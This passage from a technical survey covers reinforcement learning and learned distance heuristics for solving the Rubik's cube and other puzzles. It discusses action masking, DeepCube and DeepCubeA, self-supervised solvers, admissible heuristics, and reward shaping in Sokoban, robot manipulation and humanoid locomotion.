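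"A Closer Look at Invalid Action Masking in Policy Gradient Algorithms" compared masking invalid actions with penalizing them in μRTS, a simple real-time strategy game in which workers harvest resources. The agent received a reward of 1 when a worker collected a resource and another 1 when the worker brought it back to base. For each action, the agent had to choose a map square containing a unit it could command. Usually only two squares qualified, so a random choice was valid one time in eight on the smallest map and one time in 288 on the largest.

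Huang and Ontañón trained agents for 500,000 steps on four map sizes, with four runs for each setting. Some agents had invalid actions masked, and others received a penalty of 0, 0.01, 0.1 or 1 for each invalid action. The table gives the average returns at the end of training, using the most successful penalty for each map.

| Map size | Best return with a penalty | Return with a mask | Share of training needed with a mask |
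|---|---|---|---|
| 4×4 | 40.0 | 40.0 | 8.7% |
| 10×10 | 0.5 | 40.0 | 11.1% |
| 16×16 | 1.0 | 40.0 | 11.5% |
| 24×24 | 0.5 | 40.0 | 18.4% |

On the smallest map, a penalty of 0.01 worked as well as the mask but needed 14.3% of the training time. On the larger maps, no penalty produced more than an occasional reward. Agents with a mask found their first reward after 0.05% to 0.08% of training, or 250 to 400 steps. On the 10×10 map, agents with a penalty of 1 needed 3.43%, or about 17,000 steps. (The paper's text gives this figure for a penalty of 0.01, but its table of results gives 1.57% for that penalty.)

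The penalties reduced illegal moves. On the 24×24 map, agents without a penalty chose an invalid square in about 198 of the 200 steps in an episode. With a penalty of 0.1, they almost never did, but their average return was only 0.25. On the 4×4 map, a penalty of 1 eliminated these errors but left the agents with a return of 0. Huang and Ontañón think such a large penalty discourages exploration. An agent can avoid the penalty without harvesting anything, for example by selecting a valid unit and telling it to do nothing.

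The comparison somewhat favours masking, because the mask gave its agents information that the other agents had to learn. The mask covered only the choice of units, so its agents could still make other invalid moves, but it removed most of the search. The results also come from one simple task and one learning algorithm. They are most relevant to problems where nearly all actions are illegal. On the sliding-tile board, where four random moves in five are legal, a penalty would probably harm learning much less.

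Agents trained with masking depend on the mask because they never learn to avoid illegal actions. When Huang and Ontañón removed it after training, the average return fell from 40 to 33.5 on the smallest map and to 17.4 on the largest, where the agents chose an invalid square about 150 times per episode. On the three larger maps, they still did far better than agents trained with penalties.

The learning update must also use the mask. In a version that Huang and Ontañón call naive, the agents chose their actions with the mask, but the update used the probabilities without it. These agents reached similar returns on most maps, and even 59.6 on the smallest. But their policies changed much more sharply between updates, and on the largest map they needed 49% of the training time, compared with 18% when the update used the mask.

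For puzzles, a mask is usually easy to build. In the sliding-tile puzzle, the position of the empty slot determines which moves are legal. Bonnet and colleagues list a mask among the agent's observations for 14 of their 22 environments, and a penalty for invalid actions only for MMST. For a language model that writes cube moves, a program can restrict each choice to the names of the twelve quarter turns. The mask doesn't prevent legal but harmful moves, such as pushing a Sokoban box into a corner or making a turn that takes the cube further from solved.

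## How the cube was solved with learned distances

If each quarter turn counts as 1, a position's cost-to-go is its distance from the solved cube, meaning the fewest quarter turns needed to solve it. Starting in 2018, researchers trained neural networks to estimate this distance because a complete table would be far too large. Their programs scrambled solved cubes and learned distances outward from the goal. The rewards stayed sparse and did not depend on how many stickers were in place.

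### DeepCube

The program that McAleer and colleagues built, DeepCube, received 1 for reaching the solved cube and −1 for reaching any other position. Its network took a position as input and gave an estimate of the position's value and a probability for each of the twelve quarter turns. Each round of training had three steps:

- The program scrambled solved cubes with random turns and kept every position along the way.
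- For each of these positions, it calculated the twelve positions one turn away and added the network's value for each one to the reward for reaching it. The highest of the twelve sums became the position's target value. The turn that led to it became the target for the probabilities.
- It adjusted the network so that its outputs moved closer to the targets.

If there is no discounting and the solved cube has a value of 0, positions one, two and three turns away have values of 1, 0 and −1. Suppose the program is calculating a new target for a position three turns from solved. The network estimates 0.1 for the neighbour that is two turns from solved and about −2 for the other eleven, so the new target is −1 + 0.1 = −0.9, which is close to the correct value. The program can learn this value from a good estimate for a position one turn closer, without solving the cube from this position.

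Training sometimes diverged or settled on a useless solution. McAleer and colleagues stopped this by dividing each position's weight by the number of turns used to scramble it, so a position after one turn counted 20 times as much as a position after 20. Their formula also doesn't set the solved cube's value to 0, so adding 5 to every value would satisfy it equally well. This may have contributed to the instability.

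The network trained for 44 hours on about 8 billion positions, counting repeats. To solve a cube, DeepCube combined it with Monte Carlo tree search. This method grows a tree of positions from the scrambled cube, favouring turns that have a high value or a high probability and that it has seldom tried. Once the tree contained the solved cube, the program searched the tree for the shortest route to it. That last step shortened the median solution by three turns, mostly by removing loops.

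DeepCube solved all 640 test cubes, each scrambled with 1,000 random turns, in a median of 30 quarter turns. It took a median of ten minutes per cube, while a conventional program by Herbert Kociemba took less than a second. DeepCube's solution was at least as short as Kociemba's in 55% of cases. On 100 easier cubes, scrambled with 15 turns, it found a shortest solution 74% of the time.

The 14 most common three-turn sequences in DeepCube's solutions all consisted of a turn, a different turn, and then the reverse of the first turn. L′ B L, the opening of the corner macro described earlier, has the same form. This is one of the patterns people use to limit how much of the cube a sequence disturbs, and DeepCube learned it on its own.

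### DeepCubeA

Agostinelli, McAleer and colleagues (2019), in *Solving the Rubik's Cube with Deep Reinforcement Learning and Search*, simplified the method. The new program, DeepCubeA, had a network with a single output, the estimated cost-to-go J. Every turn cost 1, and the new target for a position s was

J′(s) = min [1 + J(s′)]

where the minimum is over the twelve positions s′ one turn away. The solved cube always has a cost-to-go of 0.

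If the estimates are stored in a table and all start at 0, the first round of this update gives every unsolved position 1 + 0 = 1. In the second round, a position one turn from solved still gets 1, because one of its neighbours is the solved cube. All other unsolved positions get 2, because each of their neighbours has an estimate of 1.

| Quarter turns from solved | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
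|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| 4 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |

Correct distances spread outward by one turn per round, so after 26 rounds the whole table would be exact. A network can't store a separate number for each position and is trained on only a tiny fraction of them, so it has to generalize, which introduces errors. Agostinelli and colleagues found that DeepCubeA learned to solve cubes near the goal first and harder ones later. Its estimates were less accurate far from the goal, but they still ranked cubes correctly by difficulty.

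The choice of training positions matters because only the solved cube's distance is certain at the start. DeepCubeA scrambled each training cube with a number of turns drawn evenly from 1 to a maximum. With a maximum of 30, one training cube in 30 is a single turn from solved, compared with one in 3.6 × 10¹⁸ random positions.

But starting near the goal is not enough by itself. Nagel's agents also trained on cubes scrambled with 1 to 26 turns, and with the sparse reward they solved only about 10% of them. REINFORCE learns about a cube ten turns from solved only from attempts that reach the solution, whereas DeepCubeA's update can learn about it from its estimates for cubes nine turns away. DeepCubeA also had far more training and used search to solve its test cubes, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the difference came from the update.

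#### The search

DeepCubeA replaced tree search with a version of A*. This works like the greedy best-first search described earlier, but the score of each position on the list also counts the turns already made:

f = λg + h

where g is the number of turns made so far, h is the network's estimate of the turns remaining, and λ is a weight between 0 and 1. Suppose position A took 10 turns to reach and looks 8 turns from solved, while position B took 4 turns and looks 12 from solved. With λ = 1, A scores 18 and B scores 16, so the search continues from B, which promises a shorter solution. With λ = 0.6, A scores 14 and B scores 14.4, so the search continues from A, which seems closer to the goal. A lower weight usually finds a solution sooner, but the solution may be longer. The program also takes many positions from the list at once, because graphics processors can evaluate thousands of them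 in parallel.

DeepCubeA solved all 1,000 test cubes, each scrambled with 1,000 to 10,000 turns. It found a shortest solution for 60.3% of them. Another 36.4% of its solutions were two turns longer than necessary, and 3.3% were four turns longer. Parity rules out solutions that are one or three turns longer.

The researchers also tested three positions at the maximum distance of 26 quarter turns. DeepCubeA found a shortest solution for each in about 19 seconds on average, while a program that guarantees shortest solutions took nearly four hours. That program needs 182 gigabytes of pattern databases, compared with 0.06 gigabytes for DeepCubeA's network.

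The same method solved every test position of several other puzzles. On the 15 puzzle, which has 15 sliding tiles on a 4×4 board, it found a shortest solution for 99.4% of random positions, but for only 3 of the 17 positions farthest from the goal. Its solutions for those 17 were 2.8 moves too long on average. A method can therefore do well on average across random positions and still make larger errors on rare ones.

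### Learning without a reward

DeepCubeA still penalized each turn. *Self-Supervision is All You Need for Solving Rubik's Cube* (Takano, 2021) removed that penalty. Takano's program scrambled solved cubes with 26 random turns and trained a network to predict, after each turn, which turn had just been made. To solve a cube, the program reversed the predicted turn and repeated this until the cube was solved.

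The method works because random turns are more likely to reach a position by a short route than by a particular longer one. For example, if all twelve turns are equally likely, two random turns produce the scramble R then U with a probability of 1 in 144, while any particular four-turn route to the same position has a probability of 1 in 20,736. When this position appears in training, the last turn was therefore usually U, and reversing it is the first step of the shortest solution.

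The argument is weaker for distant positions. Many long routes lead to each of them, and a wrong turn may be the most frequent last turn among those routes. Takano therefore ranked whole routes by multiplying the probabilities of their turns. A route whose two turns have probabilities of 0.6 and 0.8 scores 0.48, so it ranks above a route with 0.9 and 0.5, which scores 0.45.

The program used beam search, which repeatedly extends all its current routes by one turn and keeps a fixed number of the best. That number is the beam width. A width of 128 was enough to solve all 1,000 of DeepCubeA's test cubes. The table gives Takano's results for a width of 262,144, with two versions of DeepCubeA for comparison.

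| Solver | Average solution in quarter turns | Shortest solutions found | Positions searched per cube |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal solver with 182 GB of tables | 20.64 | 100% | 2.1 million |
| Takano | 21.26 | 69.6% | 4.2 million |
| DeepCubeA, later version | 21.35 | 65.0% | 8.2 million |
| DeepCubeA, as published | 21.50 | 60.3% | 6.6 million |

Takano's network trained on 2 billion scrambles of 26 positions each, or 52 billion positions in total, about five times the 10 billion single positions used to train DeepCubeA. Takano counts each scramble as one example, and so reports that his network needed only a fifth of DeepCubeA's training data. Neither count gives a complete comparison, because DeepCubeA also had to evaluate twelve neighbours to calculate each target.

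The agent has no reward to exploit. Training defines the goal only by starting every scramble from the solved cube. The network learns to undo random scrambles, which gives short solutions only because short scrambles are more likely than long ones.

### Learned distances as a reward

Lin and Liang brought learned distances back into reward shaping with their reward for the 2×2×2 cube. To train a network to estimate the distance between two positions, they started from a randomly scrambled cube, made random moves, and labelled each new position with the number of moves made since the start. The label is never below the true distance but can be well above it, because some moves cancel out or lead to a position with a shorter route. The network trained first on random moves and later on the agent's own attempts. The better of two designs reached a rank correlation of 0.90 with true distances,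 as mentioned earlier, and the other reached 0.83.

The agent then trained on fully scrambled cubes with a policy gradient method called PPO. Its reward was −log₁.₂ of the estimated distance to the goal, with 100 for solving the cube. The distance-based reward rises fastest near the goal. Going from two moves away to one raises it by 3.8, while going from 14 to 13 raises it by only 0.4.

The policy solved this cube 99.4% of the time without search, compared with 80.0% for Nagel's best agent trained on it with a sticker-based reward. A better heuristic probably explains part of the difference, but the networks and training also differed. Lin and Liang did not test the 3×3×3 cube, which they expect to need a much larger network.

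#### Why a negative level reward does not pay for waiting

This is a level reward, like the one that led Nagel's agent to linger, but it is negative, which removes that incentive. Suppose an agent is two moves from solved, can stay where it is, and has a discount factor of 0.99. Under Lin and Liang's reward, waiting forever earns −3.8 per step, or a discounted total of about −380. Solving the cube earns 0 for the first move and 100 for the second, which is worth 99 after discounting. Even without the bonus, solving would be worth 0, far more than waiting.

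Under the positive level reward discussed earlier, 1 − d/26, waiting at the same position earns 0.92 per step, or about 92 in total, while solving earns 1.95. Both rewards rank positions in the same order, but ending the episode stops further gains under the positive reward and further penalties under the negative one.

If the distances were exact, the negative reward would also keep the shortest solutions best, at least without discounting. One move changes the true distance by at most one, so any route from a position eight moves away must pass through every distance from seven down to one. The shortest route incurs the penalty for each distance once, and a longer route incurs additional penalties.

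Errors in the network can undo this protection. The logarithm of a number below 1 is negative, so an estimated distance of 0.5 gives a reward of +3.8. An agent that could stay at an unsolved position with that estimate would earn up to 380, more than the bonus for solving the cube. A designer can prevent this by raising every estimate below 1 to 1. Estimates above 1 give negative rewards, so an agent that can quit has a reason to do so, as it does with a move cost.

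### Larger cubes and less search

Random scrambles can also supply distances without any update rule. In *A Machine Learning Approach That Beats Large Rubik's Cubes* (2025), Chervov, Khoruzhii and colleagues made random turns from the solved cube, never immediately undoing a turn. They trained a network to predict the average number of turns that led to each position, then used its predictions to guide a beam search.

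In *Learning Shortest Paths with Generative Flow Networks*, Morozov, Maksimov and colleagues (2026) compared this method with their own. They trained one policy to scramble the solved cube and another to unscramble it. The training aimed to make each route's probability the same under both policies, and it penalized long routes. They proved that when the average route is as short as possible, the unscrambling policy follows only shortest solutions. Their training only approximates this minimum, so they also used beam search.

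The table shows the share of cubes each method solved in at most 100 turns. Morozov and colleagues count about 1.7 × 10⁴⁷ states for the 4×4×4 cube.

| Beam width | 3×3×3, Chervov and colleagues | 3×3×3, Morozov and colleagues | 4×4×4, Chervov and colleagues | 4×4×4, Morozov and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 47.1% | – | – |
| 8 | 0.1% | 98.4% | 0% | 7% |
| 64 | 68.7% | 100% | 0% | 27% |
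| 512 | 100% | 100% | 0% | 74% |
| 4,096 | 100% | 100% | 16% | 100% |
| 32,768 | 100% | 100% | 69% | 100% |
| 262,144 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

With a beam width of 1, the program takes whichever turn the network rates best, and the network of Chervov and colleagues solved no 3×3×3 cubes this way. A likely reason is that the number of random turns is a poor measure of distance once a cube is well scrambled. A position 20 turns from solved can be the result of 22, 26 or 30 random turns, so the average number of random turns behind it hardly differs from the average for a position 19 turns away. A small prediction error can then make a wrong turn look best. A search with a wide beam can recover from such errors because it keeps many alternatives.

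With enough search, the two methods found solutions of almost equal length. At a beam width of 262,144, solutions of the 3×3×3 cube averaged 21.15 turns for Chervov and colleagues' method and 21.20 for Morozov and colleagues'. On the 4×4×4 cube, at a beam width of about 2.1 million, the averages were 53.5 and 53.9. The policy was faster, taking 1.7 seconds per 3×3×3 cube instead of 6.2, because it rates all twelve turns in one evaluation, while a distance network must evaluate the twelve resulting positions separately.

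### Positions that still look too close

Wide searches had also hidden faults in DeepCubeA's estimates. Hadar, Agostinelli and Shperberg (2025), in *Beyond Single-Step Updates*, trained new networks with DeepCubeA's method and tested them on 200 of its cubes, allowing ten minutes for each. The search solved every cube when it expanded at least 100 positions at a time, but only 68.8% when it expanded one at a time and so depended most on the estimates.

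Hadar and colleagues attribute this to depression regions, groups of positions whose estimated distance is far too low. Because a search favors low estimates, it goes to the positions where the network's errors are largest and may explore thousands of them before leaving. Random scrambles seldom produce these positions, so training does little to correct their estimates.

Several positions sampled from such regions had most variables at their goal values but were many moves from solved. In one example, a sliding puzzle with 35 tiles had nearly all of them in place. The network trained with DeepCubeA's method estimated a distance of 3.1 moves, while six networks trained with the improved method estimated between 14.6 and 16.3. The first network made the same mistake as the sticker score, although nobody had programmed it to count correct pieces.

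The repair changes the training in two ways. The program runs a short search from each scrambled position, expanding 10, 50 or 100 positions, and trains on the positions it finds, including the misleading ones that attract the search. It can also calculate targets from the edge of the searched area instead of from the nearest neighbours.

Suppose one neighbour of a position has a mistaken estimate of 3, and all other positions nearby have an estimate of 12. DeepCubeA's update gives the position a target of 1 + 3 = 4. A search that goes through the mistaken neighbour reaches positions two turns away with an estimate of 12, so that route gives a target of 2 + 12 = 14. Other routes may give 13, but none gives 4.

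Both versions of the repair solved every test Rubik's cube with a search that expanded one position at a time, when the training searches had expanded 10 positions. Longer training searches did not always help, since both versions left some cubes unsolved in the same test when the training searches had expanded 100 positions. Changing only the training positions worked better on the cube than also changing the targets, but the opposite was true on Lights Out, a puzzle about switching off a grid of lights.

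#### Estimates that are too high

An estimate that is too low slows the search, while one that is too high can make it miss the shortest solution. Futuhi and Sturtevant (2025), in *Learning Admissible Heuristics for A\**, proved that if A* can return to a position when it finds a shorter route there, its solution exceeds the shortest by no more than the largest overestimate along a shortest solution. For example, if no estimate along a shortest solution is more than two turns too high, the solution A* finds is at most two turns too long.

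The limit applies to the ordinary score, where λ = 1. Setting λ to 0.6 ranks positions as if every estimate were divided by 0.6, so even a correct estimate of 20 turns is treated as about 33. The theorem then guarantees only that a solution is at most 13 turns too long, and DeepCubeA's actual solutions were much closer to the shortest length than that.

Futuhi and Sturtevant also trained networks to reproduce pattern databases for the 3×3×3 cube, with a training objective that penalizes overestimates. About one estimate in a million was still too high, though the network for the eight corners had no overestimates. Training these networks requires calculating the databases first.

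In *Learning Empirically Admissible Neural Heuristics for Combinatorial Search*, Sahay (2026) tried to avoid overestimates without such tables. He lowered every training target by 0.1 and penalized an estimate above its target 100 times as heavily as one below it. After training, he planned to subtract the largest remaining overestimate from all estimates. On the 2×2×2 cube, a network trained in the usual way overestimated 24% of test positions, while his overestimated none.

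The protection made the search less effective. With a limit of 1,000 positions, the search solved 58% of cubes with the protection and 74% with the usual network. The usual network's solutions were on average only 0.03% longer than the shortest possible, so there was little room to shorten them.

Sahay's check could also miss overestimates, because it compared estimates on this cube with the number of scrambling turns, which can exceed the true distance but is never less. If ten turns produce a position that is eight turns from solved, an estimate of 9.5 is too high by 1.5 but passes the check. The final correction can therefore be too small, although he cites the use of scrambling turns as a reason to call it conservative.

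### What learned distances require

These methods do not need a hand-written heuristic, but they depend on conditions that the cube meets unusually well. *The DeepXube Software Package for Solving Pathfinding Problems with Learned Heuristic Functions* (Agostinelli, 2026) lists what a user must supply to apply them to a new kind of problem: a way to generate problems, a way to choose a valid action, a function that returns the result and cost of any action, and a test for whether a state meets the goal.

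The function that returns the result of each turn has to be accurate and fast. If it is slightly wrong, the network will learn distances for a slightly different puzzle. Speed matters because DeepCubeA calculated twelve turns for each of its 10 billion training positions, a total of 120 billion turns. A robot turning a real cube once per second would need about 3,800 years to make that many. Solving a single cube took a search of 6.6 million positions, which would take the same robot 77 days even if it never had to return to an earlier position.

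Lin and Liang's policy solved nearly all 2×2×2 cubes without search, and Morozov and colleagues' policy solved almost half of the 3×3×3 cubes without it. But every method that solved all the 3×3×3 test cubes used search.

Generating training positions from the goal requires a known goal state and a way to move backwards from it. On the cube, every turn has an inverse, so a scramble played backwards is a solution. In Sokoban, the player can only push boxes, so Agostinelli and colleagues generated DeepCubeA's training positions by pulling boxes away from their targets, which required backward moves written specially for the game. DeepCubeA then solved all 1,000 test puzzles.

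For robots and chemical reactions, where actions are often hard to reverse, Agostinelli describes a different approach. The program starts from an ordinary state, takes random actions, and treats the state where it ends up as the goal. The network receives this goal as a second input and learns distances to many goals, much as Lin and Liang's network did for pairs of positions. If an attempt fails, the program can still learn from it by treating a state it reached as the goal. This approach removes the need to move backwards, but the random actions have to produce goals similar to the ones the user wants. A robot arm that moves at random may never stack two bricks, so its network would have to estimate the distance to a stack without having trained on one.

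## When an imperfect distance helps, and how to limit its harm

A reward for getting closer to a goal works well when the agent seldom has to move away from the goal first. *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (Akkaya, Andrychowicz et al., 2019), from OpenAI, describes using such a reward to train a humanoid robot hand to turn the faces of a real cube. Kociemba's program worked out the sequence of face turns, and the hand only had to carry them out.

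Each subgoal was either a rotation, which turns the top face by 90 degrees, or a flip, which brings a different face to the top. At every time step, the agent's reward was the amount by which it had reduced its distance to the current subgoal. It earned another 5 for reaching the subgoal and lost 20 for dropping the cube. The bonus gave it a reason to finish, as Nagel's solving bonus did.

The distance was physical, so a face that has turned 60 of its 90 degrees has 30 left, and the hand can complete the turn without undoing any of that progress. Sticker counts lack this property because the pieces interfere with one another, but here the solver had already dealt with that interference. Each subgoal took the cube one step further along a known solution, much like the only kind of subgoal that Korf had accepted as useful. During training, the hand practised only random rotations and flips,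 not solutions. Some mechanical interference remained because a partly turned face locks the faces perpendicular to it, so if the faces were out of line, the next subgoal included straightening them.

The penalty for dropping the cube could still have discouraged the agent from trying. Suppose it drops the cube with probability q on each subgoal and otherwise succeeds. Ignoring the distance reward and discounting, an attempt earns 5(1 − q) − 20q on average, which is positive only if q is below 20%. An agent that drops the cube more often than that would earn more by holding it still until time ran out, after 800 steps or about a minute. The distance reward gives such an agent some reason to move, because the agent earns something for part of a turn.

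The hand needed more than a suitable reward. On the easier task of turning a block to a target orientation, Akkaya and colleagues compared two policies with the same reward and training time. The first trained in simulations whose friction, sizes and other properties varied within ranges set by people. It averaged 42.5 targets in a row in simulation, out of a maximum of 50, but only 2.7 on the real hand. For the second, a program widened the ranges whenever the policy did well, and this policy averaged 13.3 on the real hand. Because the reward was the same for both, the comparison does not show how much the distance reward contributed.

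### Solver distances in Sokoban

No physical distance in Sokoban reliably measures progress through the whole puzzle, because a player may have to push a box away from its target to let another one through. In *Potential-based Reward Shaping in Sokoban*, Yang, Preuss and Plaat (2021) instead measured distance by running A* search from each new position the agent reached. The potential was minus the number of steps in the solution A* found. A step along the solution earned 1 and a step that lengthened the solution lost 1, in addition to the usual Sokoban rewards for placing boxes and finishing.

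The distances may not have been exact, because the printed formula for the solver's heuristic adds the distances between every misplaced box and every free target. With several boxes, this sum can overestimate the remaining work, and A* may then return a solution that is longer than necessary.

The agents trained on 100 puzzles with one box, 100 with two boxes and 60 with three. The one-box puzzles took 6.5 steps to solve on average. Agents could learn them without shaping, but learned about four times faster with it. The puzzles with two or three boxes took about 12 steps on average. Agents with shaping learned to solve them within 50,000 steps of experience, while agents without it reached a success rate of only about 20%. The tests used the same puzzles as the training, so they don't show whether the agents could solve new ones.

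Dead ends needed separate treatment because a ruined puzzle has no distance to the goal. When the agent made the puzzle unsolvable with a push from a position d steps from the goal, it lost d + 1 and received no shaping rewards afterwards. This rule is not potential-based, since the loss depends on where the agent made its mistake. If an agent starts 12 steps from the goal and ruins the puzzle immediately, it loses 13. If it first gets to three steps from the goal, it earns 9 and then loses 4, which leaves it with 5. Solving the puzzle still earns more, but the second failure earns 18 more than the first, although both leave the puzzle unsolvable.

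The formula also leaves out γ, which was 0.99 in training. This matters little here because the potential is negative, so it gives the agent no incentive to delay.

Yang and colleagues point out that the method stops working when the puzzles become too hard for the search. When the search does work, the designer already has a program that solves every position the agent meets. Training adds a single network that can play many puzzles without searching.

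### How much data a good estimate saves

An inexact estimate can still help if it is good enough to rule out part of the problem. *Unpacking Reward Shaping* (Gupta, Zhai and colleagues, 2022) works out how much less an agent then has to explore. The analysis starts from UCBVI, an algorithm that adds a bonus to the estimated value of each action. The bonus is roughly proportional to one over the square root of the number of times the agent has tried the action, so the agent favors actions it knows little about. In the worst case, the agent still has to visit every state.

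Their version, UCBVI-Shaped, also receives an estimate Ṽ of each state's optimal value V*. The estimate may be too low, but only by a limited factor β:

V*(s) ≤ βṼ(s)

The algorithm uses the estimate to shrink the exploration bonus in states that look poor and to cap its own value for each state at βṼ(s).

The cap lets the agent ignore parts of the problem. Suppose that the best possible return from a junction is 15, that turning right earns nothing immediately, and that the estimate for the state on the right is 8. If β is 1.5, turning right can be worth at most 1.5 × 8 = 12, so it must be a mistake. The algorithm can work this out without being given the figure of 15, because its value for the best action is deliberately optimistic and, with high probability, never falls below 15. After enough visits, the right turn looks worse than the best action, so the agent stops taking it and stops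 visiting every state that it could reach only by turning right. If β is 2, the cap is 2 × 8 = 16, which is above 15, so the estimate doesn't rule out turning right.

Gupta and colleagues measure the cost of learning as regret, the total return that the agent loses over T attempts compared with an optimal policy. With high probability, the largest term in their upper bound grows in proportion to

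HβṼₘₐₓ √(S × A × T)

where H is the length of an attempt, Ṽₘₐₓ is the highest estimate, A is the number of actions and S is the number of states that the estimate did not rule out. Halving S therefore halves the number of attempts needed to bring this term down to a given average loss per attempt.

The algorithm was tested in small mazes, with optimal values distorted by random factors as its estimates. It helped most when the agent started in the middle of a long corridor with the goal at one end, because the estimates ruled out the other half. When the agent and the goal were at opposite ends, there was little to rule out and the gain was much smaller. Values of β up to 1.5 made little difference, but very large ones slowed learning, especially where only a few paths led to the goal. The designer doesn't have to know β in advance if the distortion is moderate, since a program that tried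 several values during training did about as well.

On the cube, Korf's pattern databases give caps of this kind. When a table shows that an attempt has too few turns left to solve the cube, its value is zero and the agent can ignore everything that follows.

The sticker score gives no useful cap. At γ = 0.99, a typical random position has a value of 0.83 and a score of 0.26, so β must be at least 3.2. The cap then exceeds 1, the highest possible value, for every position with 17 or more correct stickers. Positions with fewer correct stickers than average need an even larger β. The theory therefore explains why some imperfect estimates help, but it gives no reason to expect much from this one.

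### When sparse rewards did better

Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Hindsight Experience Replay*, found that their robot-arm agents learned better from sparse rewards than from shaped ones. Their method lets the agent learn from failed attempts. The policy receives a goal as part of its input, and the program stores every attempt twice, once with the intended goal and once with the attempt's final state as the goal. If the arm pushes a box to the wrong place, the second copy records a successful push to that place, and the agent learns from it without any measure of distance.

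Andrychowicz and colleagues first illustrate goal relabelling with a row of n bits. Each action flips one bit, and the agent receives −1 at every step until the row matches a target. A standard learning algorithm could solve rows of only up to 13 bits. With relabelled goals, it could solve rows of up to 50 bits, and a 50-bit row has about 10¹⁵ possible states. They acknowledge that a distance reward would also have worked here. The puzzle is the same as Allen and colleagues' lock with two digits per dial and one dial per action, where the number of wrong dials equals the true distance.

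The arm had three harder tasks: pushing a box to a target, hitting a puck so that it stopped at a target out of reach, and lifting a box to a point in the air. The basic algorithm learned none of them from the sparse reward without relabelling, but with it, sparse rewards worked better than shaped ones. Andrychowicz and colleagues take this as a sign that shaped rewards are often a compromise on the designer's real goal, which is success.

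An example shows how the compromise can arise. Suppose that the puck must stop within 2 centimetres of the target. One policy always stops it 3 centimetres away. Another stops it exactly on the target half the time and 10 centimetres away otherwise. The first policy scores higher under a reward for small distances, because its average miss is 3 centimetres instead of 5, even though it never succeeds. The second scores higher under the sparse reward, because it succeeds half the time.

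A peer reviewer for NeurIPS, the conference where the paper appeared, found the harm from shaping interesting but asked for a test on a task where shaping is known to work by itself. Without that test, the result may reflect these particular distance rewards more than the general effect of combining shaping with relabelling.

On the cube, relabelling would turn every failed attempt into a solution for a different starting position, because a sequence of turns rearranges the pieces in the same way wherever they are. Takano's method relies on a similar fact. But the solutions would usually be longer than necessary, and the network would still have to generalize from them.

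#### Using a second attempt to escape a dead end

Distance rewards can also trap the agent in a local optimum. If a wall stands between the agent and its goal, the closest point it can easily reach may be right against the wall, and to go around, it must first move away from the goal. The position with 44 correct stickers is the same kind of trap.

Trott and colleagues (2019), in *Keeping Your Distance*, kept the distance reward but added a correction called Sibling Rivalry. The agent makes two attempts with the same policy, starting state and goal, and each attempt indicates where the policy tends to get stuck. The agent earns reward for approaching the goal and for avoiding those places, so a policy that always ends up against the same wall no longer gets the full reward for being close to the goal. As the agent learns to solve the task, the reward becomes the original sparse one.

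Trott and colleagues tested the method on tasks that included navigating mazes and building structures in Minecraft. It succeeded where an ordinary distance reward failed. Curiosity rewards and goal relabelling also did poorly, so relabelling cannot always replace shaping. An agent that practises only on goals it has already reached may learn little about a goal on the far side of a maze.

At the cube position with 44 correct stickers, the correction would push the agent to move elsewhere without indicating which way to go.

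### Potential-based rewards on a running robot

Potential-based shaping is guaranteed to leave the best policy unchanged, but robotics researchers have rarely used it. Jeon, Heim and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards for Learning Humanoid Locomotion*, compared it with ordinary level rewards on a simulated humanoid robot learning to run. The basic reward was mainly for matching a commanded speed and turning rate, and they added rewards for keeping the body upright, holding it 0.60 metres high and keeping the legs symmetrical. One group of agents received these additions as level rewards at every step, while another received only the changes in them.

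Over ten training runs of each kind, the potential-based agents on average learned only slightly faster and scored only slightly higher on the basic reward. Their results were more consistent, with a variance between runs of 0.95, compared with 1.91 for the level rewards and 2.03 for the basic reward alone.

The two kinds of reward differed most clearly when the researchers multiplied the weight of each added reward by factors from 0.1 to 10. With large weights, the agents given level rewards concentrated on the added rewards and ran worse. Rewarding an upright body did the most harm, because a running body naturally leans and sways. The potential-based agents were much less sensitive to the weights. Even at the normal weights, the agents given level rewards kept the body at an average height of 0.596 metres, almost exactly the designers' target, while the potential-based agents averaged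 0.639 metres. The designers had chosen the target by hand, and it was evidently not the height at which the robot ran best.

Agents trained with only the basic reward often ran with their legs turned inward, which probably helped them stay upright early in training but made fast turns difficult. Both kinds of shaping corrected this. If potential-based shaping leaves the best policy unchanged, the gait was probably a local optimum that shaping helped the agents avoid.

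The guarantee did not strictly hold in this experiment, because Jeon and colleagues left γ out of the shaping formula after finding that it made training unstable. They used the plain difference instead, while the agent's own γ was 0.99. By the decomposition given earlier, this leaves a level reward worth 1% of the full one at the same weight, which is small enough to explain why the agents still behaved much as the theory predicts.

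### Requiring the agent to beat its heuristic

A guarantee about the best policy is little help if training never gets near it. Lee, Hong and Agrawal (2024), in *Going Beyond Heuristics by Imposing Policy Improvement as a Constraint*, propose a different requirement. Let J be a policy's return from the task's own reward and H its return from the heuristic reward. Their method, HEPO, looks for a policy π that maximizes

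J(π) + H(π), subject to J(π) ≥ J(π_H)

where π_H is a second policy trained on the heuristic reward alone. The agent may use the heuristic, but it must do at least as well at the real task as a policy that cares about nothing else.

The program trains both policies at the same time, and each collects half of the experience. The main policy's reward is the heuristic reward plus (1 + α) times the task reward. If the heuristic policy completes 30% of its tasks and the main policy completes 20%, α rises and the task reward counts for more. Once the main policy completes more than the heuristic policy, α falls. The designer therefore doesn't have to find a fixed weight that suits all of training.

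Lee and colleagues tested HEPO on 29 simulated robot tasks, most of which involve handling objects. The table gives the average task return over the middle half of all runs, scaled so that on each task a random policy scores 0 and the heuristic policy scores 1.

| Training reward | Normalized task return |
|---|---|
| Task reward only | 0.17 |
| Heuristic reward only | 0.98 |
| Both, with a fixed weight | 0.84 |
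| Task reward plus potential-based shaping | 0.02 |
| Both, but required to match a policy trained on the task reward | 0.27 |
| Both, but required to match the heuristic policy (HEPO) | 1.13 |

HEPO did better than the heuristic reward alone in an estimated 62% of comparisons. In a 2025 revision, Lee and colleagues conclude more generally that keeping the best policy unchanged does not guarantee better performance, and that designers should aim for improvement instead.

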